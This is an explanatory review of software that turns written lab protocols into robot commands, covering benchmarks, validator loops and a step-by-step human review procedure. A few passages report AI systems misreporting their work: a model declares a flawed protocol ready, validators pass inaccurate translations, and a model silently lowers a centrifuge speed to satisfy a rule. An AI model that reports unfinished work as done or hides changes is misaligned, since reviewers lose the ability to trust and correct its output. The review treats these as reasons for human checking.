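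PRISM's simulation contains no liquids, chemical reactions or biology, so a researcher reviews the file afterwards to confirm that it performs the right operations with the right values. The researcher also looks for changes to the science that the model made while fixing a collision, the same risk as with BioProAgent's lowered centrifuge speed. In a longer workflow for staining cells, all six models passed the simulation on the first attempt, but they had translated "room temperature" into values between 22 and 25 °C. When the instructions called for storing a sealed plate at 4 °C indefinitely, GPT-5 set the time to 24 hours and left a note asking the researcher to adjust it.

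The researchers also tested whether a model could replace the simulation by reviewing its own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan in which two plates would end up in the plate reader at the same time. When asked to look for mistakes, the model found the conflict and moved the first plate elsewhere. When asked again, it found that this plate now blocked another transfer and fixed that too. It then reported that the protocol was ready, although the file still pushed plates into closed instruments and turned some of them the wrong way round. In this test of one model on one task, the model found the conflicts visible in the text but missed those that depended on the shape of the equipment.

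The DNA-copying protocol eventually ran on the real robots without human intervention. The test wells gave a strong signal, the control wells did not, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist obtained by hand.

### Errors that break no rule

A file that calls for sugar instead of baking soda still passes checks for valid units, enough liquid and a clear path for the arm. So far, the only automatic check for this kind of semantic error is another language model. In *BioProBench* (2026), a benchmark built from 27,000 human-written protocols, ten widely used models did well on general understanding of protocols but much worse on tasks that required precise quantities, deeper reasoning or awareness of safety.

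LabCompiler puts such a check at the start, before the software translates the text into a formal file. Li and colleagues call this stage the protocol firewall. A language model looks for defects in the written protocol and proposes the smallest change that would fix each one. A screening step then compares the new version with the original to check that the change solves the problem and alters nothing else. After at most 12 unsuccessful rounds, the software marks the protocol as unresolved and does not automate it. If the software cannot justify a value from the text, it is supposed to leave the gap and ask a person. It records the problem, the evidence and the correction for each accepted change. Protocols that pass are labeled "verified", which the developers define as an internal status, not proof that the science is correct. LabCompiler converts only these protocols into its 26 standard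 actions and, where a suitable machine exists, into device code.

To test the firewall, Li and colleagues built a benchmark with two parts. For the larger part, they took published biology protocols that experts had selected and planted one error in each. This gave 2,000 test protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of error, and five biologists with doctorates reviewed a fifth of them. The other 259 protocols came from student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, and contained the students' own errors. Experts wrote the corrections.

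Each system had to identify the kind of error and repair the protocol without a list of possible corrections. A repair earned two points if it fully solved the problem, one if it had a minor flaw, and none if the error remained or the repair introduced a new one. The table gives the percentage of errors identified, followed by the repair score on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, working from a direct prompt, were two of the strongest models in the test.

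| Planted error, with a harmless equivalent | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step: nobody dissolves the dye before it goes into the wells | 80 / 39 | 78 / 39 | 80 / 39 | 94 / 44 |
| Vague instruction: "100 µL of water" becomes "an appropriate amount" | 48 / 27 | 47 / 25 | 50 / 31 | 64 / 35 |
| Wrong value or material: sugar replaces baking soda | 73 / 53 | 79 / 61 | 79 / 54 | 86 / 64 |
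| Inconsistent steps: fill 8 wells, then measure 12 | 48 / 55 | 54 / 56 | 59 / 64 | 67 / 72 |
| Average | 62 / 43 | 65 / 45 | 67 / 47 | 78 / 54 |

Vague instructions were the hardest errors for every system to repair and, for these four, also the hardest to identify. This is understandable because the original number is nowhere in the text. The scoring may make the result look worse than it is. If a system leaves the gap and asks a person to fill it, as LabCompiler should, the error remains in the protocol and the system presumably gets no credit for a repair.

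Missing steps show the opposite pattern to inconsistent ones. LabCompiler with memory recognized 94% of the missing steps but scored only 44 for repairing them, because it had to work out each missing step from general knowledge. For inconsistent steps, the correct number usually appears elsewhere in the protocol, and GPT-5.6 Sol and both versions of LabCompiler earned their highest repair scores on these steps. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better on wrong values and materials. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired these errors better than it classified them, so it repaired some correctly despite misclassifying them. The "identified" figure therefore measures classification, and a low value does not always mean the model overlooked the error.

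A separate test of the repeated screening, on 400 of the protocols, showed a similar pattern. Repeated screening raised the average repair score to 47, from 41 with a single attempt. It helped more when the protocol itself contained evidence of the error, with gains of about 10 points for inconsistent steps and 9 for wrong values, but only 3 for vague instructions and 2 for missing steps.

Most of LabCompiler's lead comes from its memory, a collection of troubleshooting advice that it writes by comparing its own repairs of 400 practice protocols with the correct versions. Without the memory, LabCompiler was barely better than the best general models, with an average repair score of 46.9 against 46.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol working through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The memory also helped on the students' protocols, which were not used in the practice. It raised identification there from 54% to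 77% and the repair score from 46 to 56, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model inside LabCompiler, reached 44% and 40 on its own. This suggests that the memory did more than teach LabCompiler what the planted errors look like, which was a concern because the practice and test errors came from the same procedure.

The student protocols are closer to what a laboratory would see, but the experts kept only those with one main defect that they could clearly identify and correct. A real draft may have several small problems, or one that biologists might disagree about.

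The repair scores also depend on language models, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the systems under test, and GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the grades, eight biologists with three to five years of experience graded a random 30% of the responses. Two of them graded each response without knowing which system had written it or what scores the model judges had given it. The average scores of experts and judges differed by less than two points. This check is more thorough than most such benchmarks get, and it makes the averages in the table credible. It does not establish that judges and experts agreed on individual repairs, because scores that were too high on some repairs and too low on others could cancel out in the average.

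A more serious gap for a laboratory is that every protocol in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often LabCompiler would flag a good protocol. Suppose that 5 protocols in 100 are wrong, and the software flags 4 of them along with a tenth of the 95 good ones. The reviewer would get about 14 warnings, 10 of them false, and might soon stop reading them carefully.

None of these scores comes from a laboratory experiment either. Jiang and colleagues (2026), who developed a related system called ProtoPilot, base their evaluation on 294 tasks from 98 trusted protocols and combine expert grading, device-level checks and real experiments. This kind of evaluation can distinguish protocols that only look plausible from those that a machine accepts and those that work.

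### What the person still has to decide

Software can't answer some questions because the answer is in neither the file nor any table it uses. Examples are how much water is "an appropriate amount", whether a trough holds dye or water, and whether something should happen between two steps. Software can still make such questions visible. LabCompiler's list of changes and GPT-5's note about storage time both point the reader to a value that somebody has to settle. But when a model lowers a centrifuge speed to satisfy a rule, the finished file doesn't mark the change, so a laboratory that uses a repair loop should show the reviewer what changed between the first draft and the last.

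People are not obviously better than current models at finding errors in a text. Li and colleagues also report results on 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols from LAB-Bench, an older biology benchmark. People answered 79% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 83% and LabCompiler 86%. GPT-4o had scored 53%. Choosing from a list is easier than finding an unmarked error, and there is no human score for the harder benchmark. But if models can match people at finding errors, the case for a human reader depends mainly on what that person knows and the software does not, such as the purpose of the experiment, that something spilled on the bench yesterday, or which white powder is in the jar.

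## How a person reviews a protocol file

A reviewer works with the protocol file, the verifier's report and the source text, which may be a published method or a typed request. Researchers have put much effort into translating procedures into XDL but little into helping people correct the results. Machi, Akiyama and colleagues (2024) point out this gap in *A framework for reviewing the results of automated conversion* and describe an interface for making these corrections, built mainly at Hokkaido University in Japan.

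### The review, step by step

Their advice to reviewers, combined with the mistakes that CLAIRify and ACRA left in files that had passed their checks, suggests the following procedure.

1. Compare the file with the source text in both directions. Go through the source and find the matching step for each action, which reveals omissions. Then go through the file and find the words behind each step and each value, which reveals inventions.
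2. Check the materials and hazards. Baking powder is not baking soda, because it also contains an acid, and it would give a different colour with red cabbage. Ask what happens when the materials meet. Vinegar and baking soda give off carbon dioxide, so the vessel has to be open and large enough for the foam.
3. Check the amounts and units. Read each number together with its unit and compare both with the source. A misplaced decimal point is easy to miss, and a number without a unit is not an amount.
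4. Follow the vessels. Note what each one holds after every step, and stop if a step uses a vessel that is empty or already contains something else.
5. Check the order. A step can be correct in itself and still come too early, for example if the stirring starts before the powder goes in.
6. Check the conditions, such as temperatures, times, stirring speeds and rates of addition. If a value has no counterpart in the source, find out where it came from.
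7. Look for implicit actions. Ask what a person at the bench would do between two steps without being told, such as stirring, rinsing a beaker or letting a liquid cool.
8. Record the decision, with the reviewer's name, the date, the exact version of the file, any changes and any open questions. If the reviewer edited the file, the verifier should check it again first, since people also misspell vessel names.

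Looking for implicit actions takes the most knowledge because the source text gives little help. According to University of York guidance on writing experimental procedures, the terse style of chemistry papers dates from when printing was expensive. A trained chemist who reads "Heated to reflux for 1 h" knows which glassware to choose and how to assemble it. Machi and colleagues note that non-experts find it hard to add a missing stirring step, since the right time depends on the compounds. A careful reader without a chemistry background could compare the amounts and follow the vessels, but a chemist should look for the missing steps.

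The record is more useful if it also describes the mistakes the reviewer found. Skreta and colleagues gave their chemists six categories: missing action, missing parameter, wrong action, wrong parameter, ambiguous value and other. A laboratory that used the same categories would know after a few months which mistakes its own translator tends to make. The record also has to identify the file by more than a title. Two of the requests that Skreta and colleagues ran on their robot arm differed only in that one called for vinegar and the other for baking soda, and the title "red cabbage test" would fit both. A checksum, a short code that software calculates from the text, would distinguish the two files and would change if anyone edited a file after approval.

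### Marked text and two candidate files

A reviewer normally compares the file with a plain-text procedure and has to find the actions in the text without help. In the interface that Machi and colleagues built, the reviewer pastes in the procedure, and ChemBERT, a language model that labels chemical text rather than writing it, marks the actions. It also links each action to its materials, times, temperatures and other details. In "Add 10 g of baking soda slowly", it would mark "Add" as the action and link it to the baking soda and to "slowly". The reviewer can then look for each marked action in the file.

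Two editors appear next to the marked text, each with a candidate XDL file. A rule-based program builds one file from the marks by matching each verb to XDL actions and each linked phrase to a property. CLAIRify writes the other, using GPT-4o instead of its original GPT-3 model. The reviewer chooses the better file as a base and consults the other wherever the base looks wrong.

The two candidates are useful together because they tend to fail in different ways. The rules cannot track several vessels, so they put nearly everything into one called "reactor". They can also lose an amount because of punctuation, such as a comma between a material's name and its mass. CLAIRify handles unusual punctuation but sometimes leaves out amounts or units that are clearly stated in the text.

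A reviewer who reads only the marked verbs will miss any action that ChemBERT missed. In the study, the rule-based program found 41 of 65 actions from ChemBERT's marks and 50 after people had corrected them. Most of the difference came from compounds that ChemBERT had failed to recognize. The reviewer can correct the marks in the interface, but has to read the unmarked words to notice that a mark is missing.

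The interface also covers only the reaction stage of a procedure. Machi and colleagues left out purification and analysis because those operations vary too much and depend on the equipment. Several of the mistakes that passed CLAIRify's original verifier concerned washing and drying, so the marks are missing where reviewers may need them most.

### The test on six procedures

Two organic chemists and a doctoral student in information science, all co-authors on the study, wrote correct XDL files for six procedures from *Organic Syntheses*. The files contained 65 explicit actions, stated in the source text, and 12 implicit ones, all stirring. The researchers counted how many of these actions each system produced. An action counted as found if the system chose the right one, even with wrong or missing details, and as exactly right only if the details were also correct.

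| Source of the file | Explicit actions found (of 65) | Explicit actions exactly right (of 65) | Implicit actions found (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthReader | 34 | 22 | 2 |
| New rules, ChemBERT's marks | 41 | 28 | 0 |
| New rules, corrected marks | 50 | 31 | 0 |
| CLAIRify with GPT-4o | 60 | 38 | 6 |
| CLAIRify and SynthReader | 60 | 45 | 7 |
| CLAIRify and new rules, ChemBERT's marks | 60 | 48 | 6 |
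| CLAIRify and new rules, corrected marks | 60 | 49 | 6 |

CLAIRify found 92% of the explicit actions but got only 58% exactly right, so more than a third of the steps it found had a wrong or missing detail. A reviewer who only confirms that every action has a step in the file would miss these errors. In two of the six procedures, CLAIRify consistently left out details, so a reviewer who notices one missing amount should expect others in the same file.

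Adding the rule-based candidate raised the number of exactly right actions from 38 to 48, but it supplied none of the actions that CLAIRify had missed altogether. Five actions were in neither file and 12 had errors in both, so a reviewer would have had to add or correct 17 of the 65 from the source text. Correcting ChemBERT's marks by hand gained only one more action, which hardly seems worth a reviewer's time if the only aim is a better second candidate.

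The figure of 48 is also a best case. Machi and colleagues counted an action as right if either file contained the right version, which assumes a reviewer who always notices the difference and picks correctly. They scored the files but did not time reviewers or count the errors they caught, so the study cannot show whether the marks or the second candidate help a person review.

The scores also ignore steps that a system invented, because they measure only how much of the correct file it reproduced. This matters because wrong actions were more common in CLAIRify's files than in SynthReader's. The scoring was also lenient in places. For example, an Add step counted as exactly right even if it left out the instruction to add the liquid drop by drop. A reviewer should be stricter when the reaction gives off heat.

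CLAIRify found half of the implicit actions. The rules found none because they use only the words in the text, so the marks cannot alert a reviewer to a missing stirring step. Six procedures are a small sample, and this version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024. Newer models would probably lose fewer details, but reviewers would still have to look for mistakes without knowing how many remained.

### Four planted errors

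The following made-up procedure uses two vessels:

> Put 50 mL of water in a cup, add 0.4 g of baking soda and stir for 1 minute. Put 40 mL of red cabbage solution in a beaker and warm it at 40 °C for 5 minutes. Add 10 mL of the soda solution to the beaker and stir for 10 seconds.

The XDL file below contains four errors.

```xml
<XDL>
  <Synthesis>
    <Hardware>
      <Component id="cup"/>
      <Component id="beaker"/>
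    </Hardware>
    <Reagents>
      <Reagent name="water"/>
      <Reagent name="baking soda"/>
      <Reagent name="red cabbage solution"/>
    </Reagents>
    <Procedure>
      <Add vessel="cup" reagent="water" volume="50 mL"/>
      <Add vessel="cup" reagent="baking soda" amount="4 g"/>
      <Add vessel="cup" reagent="red cabbage solution" volume="40 mL"/>
      <HeatChill vessel="beaker" temp="40 °C"/>
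      <Transfer from_vessel="cup" to_vessel="beaker" volume="10 mL"/>
      <Stir vessel="beaker" time="10 s"/>
    </Procedure>
  </Synthesis>
</XDL>
```

The table shows what CLAIRify's verifier should find, judging by its rules, and what a person could find with and without the source text.

| Planted error | Verifier | Reader with the file alone | Reader with the source text |
|---|---|---|---|
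| 4 g of baking soda instead of 0.4 g | Passes it | Has no reason to object | Finds it |
| No stirring after the soda goes in | Passes it | May suspect it | Finds it and the missing time |
| Cabbage solution in the cup instead of the beaker | Passes it | Sees that something is wrong | Finds it and the right vessel |
| No duration for the warming | Reports it | Finds it | Finds it and the 5 minutes |

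The verifier reports the missing duration because HeatChill requires a time, and in a verifier loop the language model will probably restore the 5 minutes from the request. But it could replace the step with HeatChillToTemp, another XDL action, which brings a vessel to a temperature without holding it there for a set time. The verifier would accept this even though the protocol no longer includes the 5 minutes. A reviewer should therefore check a value even after the loop has fixed the reported error.

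A reader can find the vessel error by tracking what each vessel contains. After three steps, the cup holds all the liquid, so the fourth step warms an empty beaker. Software that tracks volumes might not flag this, because the cup holds enough liquid for the transfer and warming an empty beaker is pointless but possible. The beaker would still end up with blue liquid in it, so the result might not look wrong either. The reader cannot tell from the file alone which line to change, because the cabbage solution may belong in the beaker or the author may have meant to warm the cup.

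Whether a reader notices the missing stir depends on what they know. A chemist may wonder how the powder is supposed to dissolve before the transfer, but may also assume that the platform stirs during additions. The source text settles this by specifying a minute of stirring. If it had read only "dissolve 0.4 g of baking soda in 50 mL of water", the stirring would have been an implicit action, and the reviewer would have had to add it and choose a time.

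The tenfold amount is the most dangerous kind of error for a reviewer who reads only the file. Four grams is a sensible mass with the right unit, and it would just about dissolve in 50 mL of water at room temperature. It would pass checks of units, contents and equipment limits, and a chemist who had not seen the source would have no reason to reject it. Anyone who can read numbers can find the error by comparing the file with the source text.

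A second candidate file might also reveal the tenfold error, because a reviewer who sees 4 g in one file and 0.4 g in the other will look up the right value. But Machi and colleagues' rules would probably have put the contents of the cup and the beaker into the same "reactor", so the second file would list the soda correctly but the vessels incorrectly. A reviewer who copies a line from it has to change the vessel name to match the base file. Machi and colleagues warn about this, and also advise checking that the base file declares every vessel and reagent in the copied lines.

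A reader can thus catch two of the four errors fairly reliably without the source. The example is invented and its steps are short, and a reader who expects exactly four errors will search harder than one who expects none, so the proportion caught can't be generalized. The tenfold amount, however, would be just as invisible in a longer file.

### Reading the file or a rendering of it

The XDL file above has 21 lines, of which six are steps. Many reviewers would rather read English sentences or look at a drawing of a plate, and software can produce these versions of the file, called renderings. A reviewer mainly needs to know how closely the rendering matches the file that the compiler will receive.

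Template sentences like those in ChemIDE, the XDL editor, can show settings that the file leaves blank. Mehr and colleagues give the example of a heating step where the user can choose between "with stirring" and "without stirring". A reviewer can easily overlook a blank stirring property in the file, but a sentence that ends in "without stirring" may prompt them to ask whether that is right.

But a template can also hide an error. If it left out repeated container names, as BioCoder does, the planted file would begin like this:

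> Add 50 mL of water to the cup. Add 4 g of baking soda. Add 40 mL of red cabbage solution. Heat the beaker to 40 °C.

In a correct file, the third sentence would end with "to the beaker". The missing words are the only sign of the error, and the passage reads well without them. The version shown to reviewers should therefore name the vessel in every sentence, even if the result is clumsy.

The human-readable version can also come first, and the machine's version is then derived from it. *ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares cell-culture protocols for a robot arm. A language model turns the written protocol into a plain-language list of small physical actions and the conditions the robot has to wait for, such as the end of an incubation. People can read and revise this list. The model then converts it into JSON function calls drawn from a fixed set of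 30 actions and four types of condition.

This fixed set prevents the model from inventing an action, but the model still chooses the action and fills in the values. If a person approves "add 0.4 g of baking soda" in the list, no rule guarantees that the function call also has 0.4 g. The translation happens after the approval, so the reviewer won't see an error in it unless they also read the JSON.

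ProtoAct's evaluation does not show how often the list and the calls differ. Liu and colleagues compared the final calls for 20 protocols with calls that people had written and experts had checked, so the scores combine mistakes from both stages. With GPT-5.3, the best of the seven models on this measure, correcting the model's sequence of actions took changes amounting to about 9% of its length on average. For a typical protocol of 44 calls, this means roughly four insertions, deletions or replacements, some of which may be harmless differences in style.

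The risk was mostly theoretical in this study, because the researchers used the JSON mainly to score the models automatically. In the robot tests, they used actions from the readable list as short instructions for separate control models trained on demonstrations of each task. A laboratory that sent the JSON to its machines would need to check it against the approved list.

Before the conversion, a component called RefineChecker uses a language model to look for four kinds of defect in the list: missing actions, missing parameters, wrong order, and steps of the wrong size, such as two physical actions in one line. It compares the list with the user's notes about the experiment. This is a sensible way to use what a scientist knows, but the check depends on the notes. If nobody writes down that the soda has to dissolve first, RefineChecker may not detect that the stirring is missing.

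The readable list is also long. Liu and colleagues annotated 22 protocols, turning 103 written steps into 910 small actions, almost nine per step. A reviewer of an average protocol would have to read about 41 actions and 12 conditions. That level of detail is useful for training a robot arm, but a biologist may find the original protocol easier to check.

Faults that involve several lines are also harder to see in a long file. One model-written plan removed the liquid from a tube of cells and soon afterwards drew a sample of "cell suspension" from the same tube, with no step in between that added fresh liquid. GPT-5.3, which the researchers used to grade the plans, reported the fault. Each line makes sense on its own, so a person would have to keep track of the tube's contents to notice it.

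After the model has written the function calls, ordinary software could use a fixed template to turn them back into sentences and show the reviewer where these differ from the approved ProtoAct list. A change from 0.4 g to 4 g would then appear as a difference between two short sentences. The reviewer would approve the function calls themselves, using the sentences as a reading aid.

Even a fixed template needs testing, because whoever wrote it may have left out a property. A laboratory can test it by changing one value in a protocol file at a time and regenerating the text. If the text stays the same after the stirring speed changes from 100 to 1,000 rpm, the template omits the speed, and the reviewer has been approving files without seeing it.

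## From the approved file to machine commands

A person's approval of a protocol file covers the machine's behaviour only if the software that turns the file into commands keeps its meaning.

A laboratory can convert the approved file into machine commands with fixed rules, with a motion planner that works out a robot arm's movements from the state of the bench, or with a language model that writes the device code. These methods fail in different ways, so they need different safeguards.

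### Fixed rules in the Chemputer

The Chemputer's compiler has to schedule rinses and find a route for each liquid through the pumps and valves. If the pump holds 10 mL, a 40 mL addition takes four strokes.

The compiler always turns the same file and graph into the same commands, so a fault in its rules repeats. If it schedules too short a rinse between vinegar and cabbage solution, every experiment with that sequence starts with a trace of acid in the beaker. A repeating fault is easier to deal with than an occasional one, because one test with coloured water can reveal the short rinse, and the correction then applies to every later run.

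### One step, 34 commands

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, by Choi and colleagues at the Korea Institute of Machinery & Materials, shows in detail how much a rule-based step adds. Their robot fills plates, washes them and measures their colour. A language model, called the parser, first rewrites a protocol as a structured list that separates steps for a person from those for the robot and assigns each liquid to a numbered reservoir. The user also supplies a plate layout that marks each well as a blank, a sample or a calibrant (a liquid of known concentration).

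A rule engine then searches for trigger words such as "wash" and "4 times", applies the matching rules and writes the commands. Choi and colleagues show the resulting commands for five steps of a typical plate test.

| Step in the structured protocol | Commands | What the rule engine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the previous solution from all wells | 14 | The volume (100 µL) and the place for the waste |
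| Wash 4 times with 300 µL | 34 | Which wells to fill together, and when to change tips |
| Dispense 100 µL from reservoir 2 | 14 | Which wells to fill together, and when to change tips |
| Incubate at room temperature for 2 hours | 4 | A heating plate set to 20 °C and a wait of 7,200 seconds |
| Read the absorbance at 450 nm | 12 | The plate's route to the reader, its lid and the reader's door |

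The five lines become 78 commands, and the true number is probably higher. The printed wash sequence covers 11 wells. The machine handles eight of them in groups of four and the other three one at a time. The whole wash needs 84 commands when counted in the same way as the other steps, with 34 for the eight wells and 50 for the other three. The number also depends on the plate layout, because the engine fills four wells at once only if they are next to each other in a row. Moving one sample to another part of the plate therefore changes the commands without changing the protocol.

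The approved line "wash 4 times with 300 µL" does not show that the printed machine sequence reuses the same tips in every cycle. The machine picks up a set of tips, fills the wells with clean liquid from the reservoir, sucks the used liquid out, empties it into the waste, and returns to the reservoir with the same tips. From the second cycle onwards, traces of the wells' contents would reach the clean liquid. The printed sequence may be a simplification, and the traces may be too small to matter. Somebody who knows the experiment should still consider the risk, but they would not know to do so from reading the approved text.

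### How Choi and colleagues tested the translation

Before the robot moves, a second language model, the validator, compares the original protocol, the structured list and the commands. It looks for missing steps, wrong values and steps in the wrong order. The parser then uses the validator's comments to try again, up to three attempts in total.

Choi and colleagues tried seven models as the parser and three as the validator, in all 21 combinations, on 30 protocols from commercial kit manuals. The protocols were for ELISA, a common test that uses antibodies to detect a substance in the wells of a plate. They measured accuracy against reference answers with this formula:

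$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\max(C_s - X_s,\ 0) + \max(C_d - X_d,\ 0)}{T_s + T_d}$$

*C* is the number of correct items, *X* the number of items in steps that the reference does not contain, and *T* the number of items in the reference. The subscript *s* stands for the structured list, where an item is a value such as a volume or a time, and *d* for the device commands, where each command also counts as an item. Steps with more items therefore weigh more. A parser that omits a wash loses at least 34 items, while one that omits an incubation loses only a few, although omitting the incubation may do more harm to the experiment.

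GPT-5 as the parser scored 0.998 before any correction, which left almost no room for the validators to improve it. For the weaker parsers, the choice of validator made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the validator, no parser improved. Choi and colleagues attribute this to these two validators passing translations too easily. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 rejected between 40% and 95% of the first attempts by the three weakest parsers, and the later attempts were hardly better. GPT-5's comments may have been less useful.

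They also conclude that correction works when the feedback comes from a different model, but the evidence for this is thin. The Llama models also received feedback from a different model, GPT-5, and it achieved nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never served as a parser, so the experiment could not test how well it checks its own work.

Even the best validator in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, approved files that were far from the reference. It eventually passed about 40% of the protocols that GPT-4.1-nano translated, yet the average accuracy of that parser's translations reached only about 0.13 overall. If every rejected translation scored zero, the ones that passed would still average no more than about a third.

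To test the rules, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 write the device commands directly and compared them with the rule engine's output. The rule engine was faster and more accurate. GPT-5 lost accuracy mainly through wrong tip use, wrong coordinates and steps in the wrong order. However, the accuracy comparison, unlike the speed comparison, favours the rule engine because the reference commands were produced by running a correct structured list through it. The test therefore could not reveal a mistake in the rules, such as an unwise reuse of tips, and it would penalise GPT-5 for a different sequence that worked equally well.

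### A run that finished with a strange result

Choi and colleagues also ran a Bradford assay to compare five batches of serum, the liquid part of blood. The assay uses a dye that turns blue when it binds to protein, so the colour indicates how much protein a liquid contains. The robot put 10 µL of blank, calibrant or serum into each well, added 200 µL of dye, shook the plate for 30 seconds, waited 10 minutes and measured the colour. The translation passed on the first attempt, and the robot completed the run.

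The readings for the five calibrants rose steadily with concentration, as expected, but the protein concentrations reported for the serum samples do not fit those readings. The samples gave readings between 0.76 and 0.82, which lie between those of the calibrants at 10 and 15 µg/mL, yet the paper reports concentrations of 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL. A straight line through the calibrants gives about 13 to 16 µg/mL, so all five reported values are too low by the same amount, roughly 11 µg/mL. The ranking of the batches is unaffected. A correction may explain the difference, but it looks like an error in the final calculation, which was also part of the protocol. Checks on volumes, tips and plate movements could not have caught such an error.

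### When a planner chooses the movements

The planner in the red cabbage experiment searches for movements that avoid collisions and meet constraints such as keeping a full beaker upright. Because the planner relies on the camera's view of the bench, the same XDL file could lead to a different grip or route if somebody had moved the beaker since the last run.

This is useful on an untidy bench, but a reviewer can't approve movements that don't exist yet and can instead approve limits on them. For the baking soda, these might be a mass between 9 and 11 g, no movement outside a marked area, and a stop if the camera can't identify the jar. The limits would also have to cover substitutions, such as shaking the lemonade instead of stirring it.

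### When a model writes the device code

A language model is the most flexible of the three because nobody has to write rules for each machine, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. LabCompiler, which corrects protocols before translating them, is a useful example because Li and colleagues measured each stage separately.

After the correction, a language model and then fixed rules convert the protocol into the 26 standard actions, which do not name any device. Two language models scored how well the result kept the meaning of the source text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores were 96.4 for the operations, 96.2 for details such as volumes and conditions, and 94.6 for the relations between steps. The output stayed nearly the same when the researchers reworded the protocol or converted its units.

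The software then groups related actions, assigns each group to a suitable device or to a person, picks the physical containers and positions, and produces device code. Li and colleagues compared the software with language models that did the same steps without the LabCompiler framework.

| System | Group assigned to the right device or person (%) | Device code that passed its checks (%) | Fidelity of the code to the experiment (0 to 100) |
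|---|---|---|---|
| LabCompiler | 74.7 | 63.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model inside LabCompiler | 47.7 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

Code passed if it met the device's limits and, where a simulator existed, ran in simulation. Eight of the 45 devices had no simulator. For these, the software only compared each command with a list of permitted commands and values. The two judges rated fidelity by whether the code performed the right actions, kept the experiment's conditions and followed its logic.

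The 63.3% is less of a concern than the fidelity score, because LabCompiler rejects code that fails and can leave the work to a person. The definition of fidelity refers to executable code, so the judges presumably rated programs that had passed the checks, and gave them little more than half marks on average. If failed programs were instead counted as zero, the ones that ran would have averaged about 85. Either way, much of the meaning preserved in the 26 actions was lost in the step to device code. A scientist could therefore have approved a list of actions that described the experiment well and still received poor device code.

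The device step in LabCompiler combines a model with software adapters that translate the actions into each device's commands, so the lower three rows better show what a model does alone. Li and colleagues note that none of these scores comes from a laboratory run.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for ProtoPilot, whose coding agent is a language model with a growing library of advice on how to use each machine. To pass, a program needed valid Python syntax and values that matched the detailed written procedure for the device, and the manufacturer's software had to accept it. That software rejects volumes outside the pipette's range, unsuitable containers and two objects in the same position.

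ProtoPilot passed 96.6% of 294 tasks, while no general-purpose model exceeded 35.0%. On 34 tasks for the Opentrons OT-2, it passed 88.2%, compared with 32.4% for OpenTrons-AI, a tool made for that robot. On three other liquid handlers, it passed between 85.3% and 91.2%. ProtoPilot's developers created the benchmark and built the system to pass its tests, so its lead would probably be smaller on other benchmarks. These percentages aren't comparable to LabCompiler's because the tasks, devices and tests differ.

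In these results too, code that is acceptable to a machine does not necessarily follow the protocol, and the reverse is also true. Jiang and colleagues scored fidelity to the protocol separately from the three tests. GPT-5.5 scored 98.3 for fidelity but passed the tests on only 17.7% of tasks. ProtoPilot scored 94.1, lower than seven of the other 12 systems. A laboratory that selected software by pass rate alone would choose ProtoPilot, and should then check the code against the approved protocol with particular care.

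Unlike LabCompiler, ProtoPilot also ran in a laboratory. It filled 96 wells, prepared dilution series and built DNA constructs in several steps, and most of this worked. Two steps of the longest experiment failed at first. ProtoPilot proposed a new design for one and changed the materials and volumes for the other, and both repeats succeeded. It can ask the user to confirm materials and instruments at certain points, and these would also be natural points for a person to approve such changes.

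### What the file leaves out

Whichever method a laboratory uses, the approved file omits many settings that the machine needs. Most never affect the result, and a reviewer who checked every one would soon stop reading carefully, so it helps to know when each kind of setting matters.

Tip changes matter when two liquids must not mix. A machine can usually add water to twelve clean wells with one tip, but if it adds blue dye and then yellow with the same tip, the yellow wells may turn slightly green. The rules of Choi and colleagues aim to prevent this carry-over and to use few tips, and these aims conflict.

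Liquid handling settings include how fast a pipette draws, how deep the tip goes and how long it waits. They make little difference for water, but honey syrup is thick and clings to the tip, so a fast draw can deliver too little. In a plate-washing example from *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the height at which the washer sucks liquid out of the well affects how much stays behind, and on some washers that height depends on the plate type the user selected. The same instruction can therefore leave more liquid in the well on one machine than on another.

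Deck positions matter most when a person loads the machine. LabCompiler's device-independent description identifies the wells that receive dye by labels such as "target-01" and leaves the choice of physical wells to a later stage. The reviewer approves how much dye each target receives, and somebody else has to put the right bottle in the position that the software picked.

Defaults cause trouble when they replace a condition that the scientist cares about. The default of 20 °C in the table of commands is one example, since a warm laboratory may be at 25 °C. Another is when the clock starts. Yang and colleagues cite an incubator manual that recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature, so the time in "incubate for 24 hours" could start when the software sends the command or much later. Such a delay is a larger fraction of a short step. If a file calls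 for warming cabbage solution at 40 °C for 5 minutes and the clock starts when the heater switches on, the solution may never reach 40 °C.

A laboratory can handle these settings once for each type of experiment. The scientist and somebody who knows the machine review the compiled commands together, write any setting that affects the result into the protocol file, and leave the rest to the rules. Later reviewers need to check only what has changed.

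### Experiment-as-Code Labs

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, want to put more of this information in the file itself. Their design is declarative: the author describes the experiment, and the software works out how to carry it out. They borrow the idea from cloud computing, where engineers describe the servers they want in a file and a program sets them up. The file lists the equipment, the values, the order of dependent steps, the waiting times and the conditions for each measurement. A compiler turns it into a graph of device operations and adds steps that the author left out, such as checks and switching equipment off at the end.

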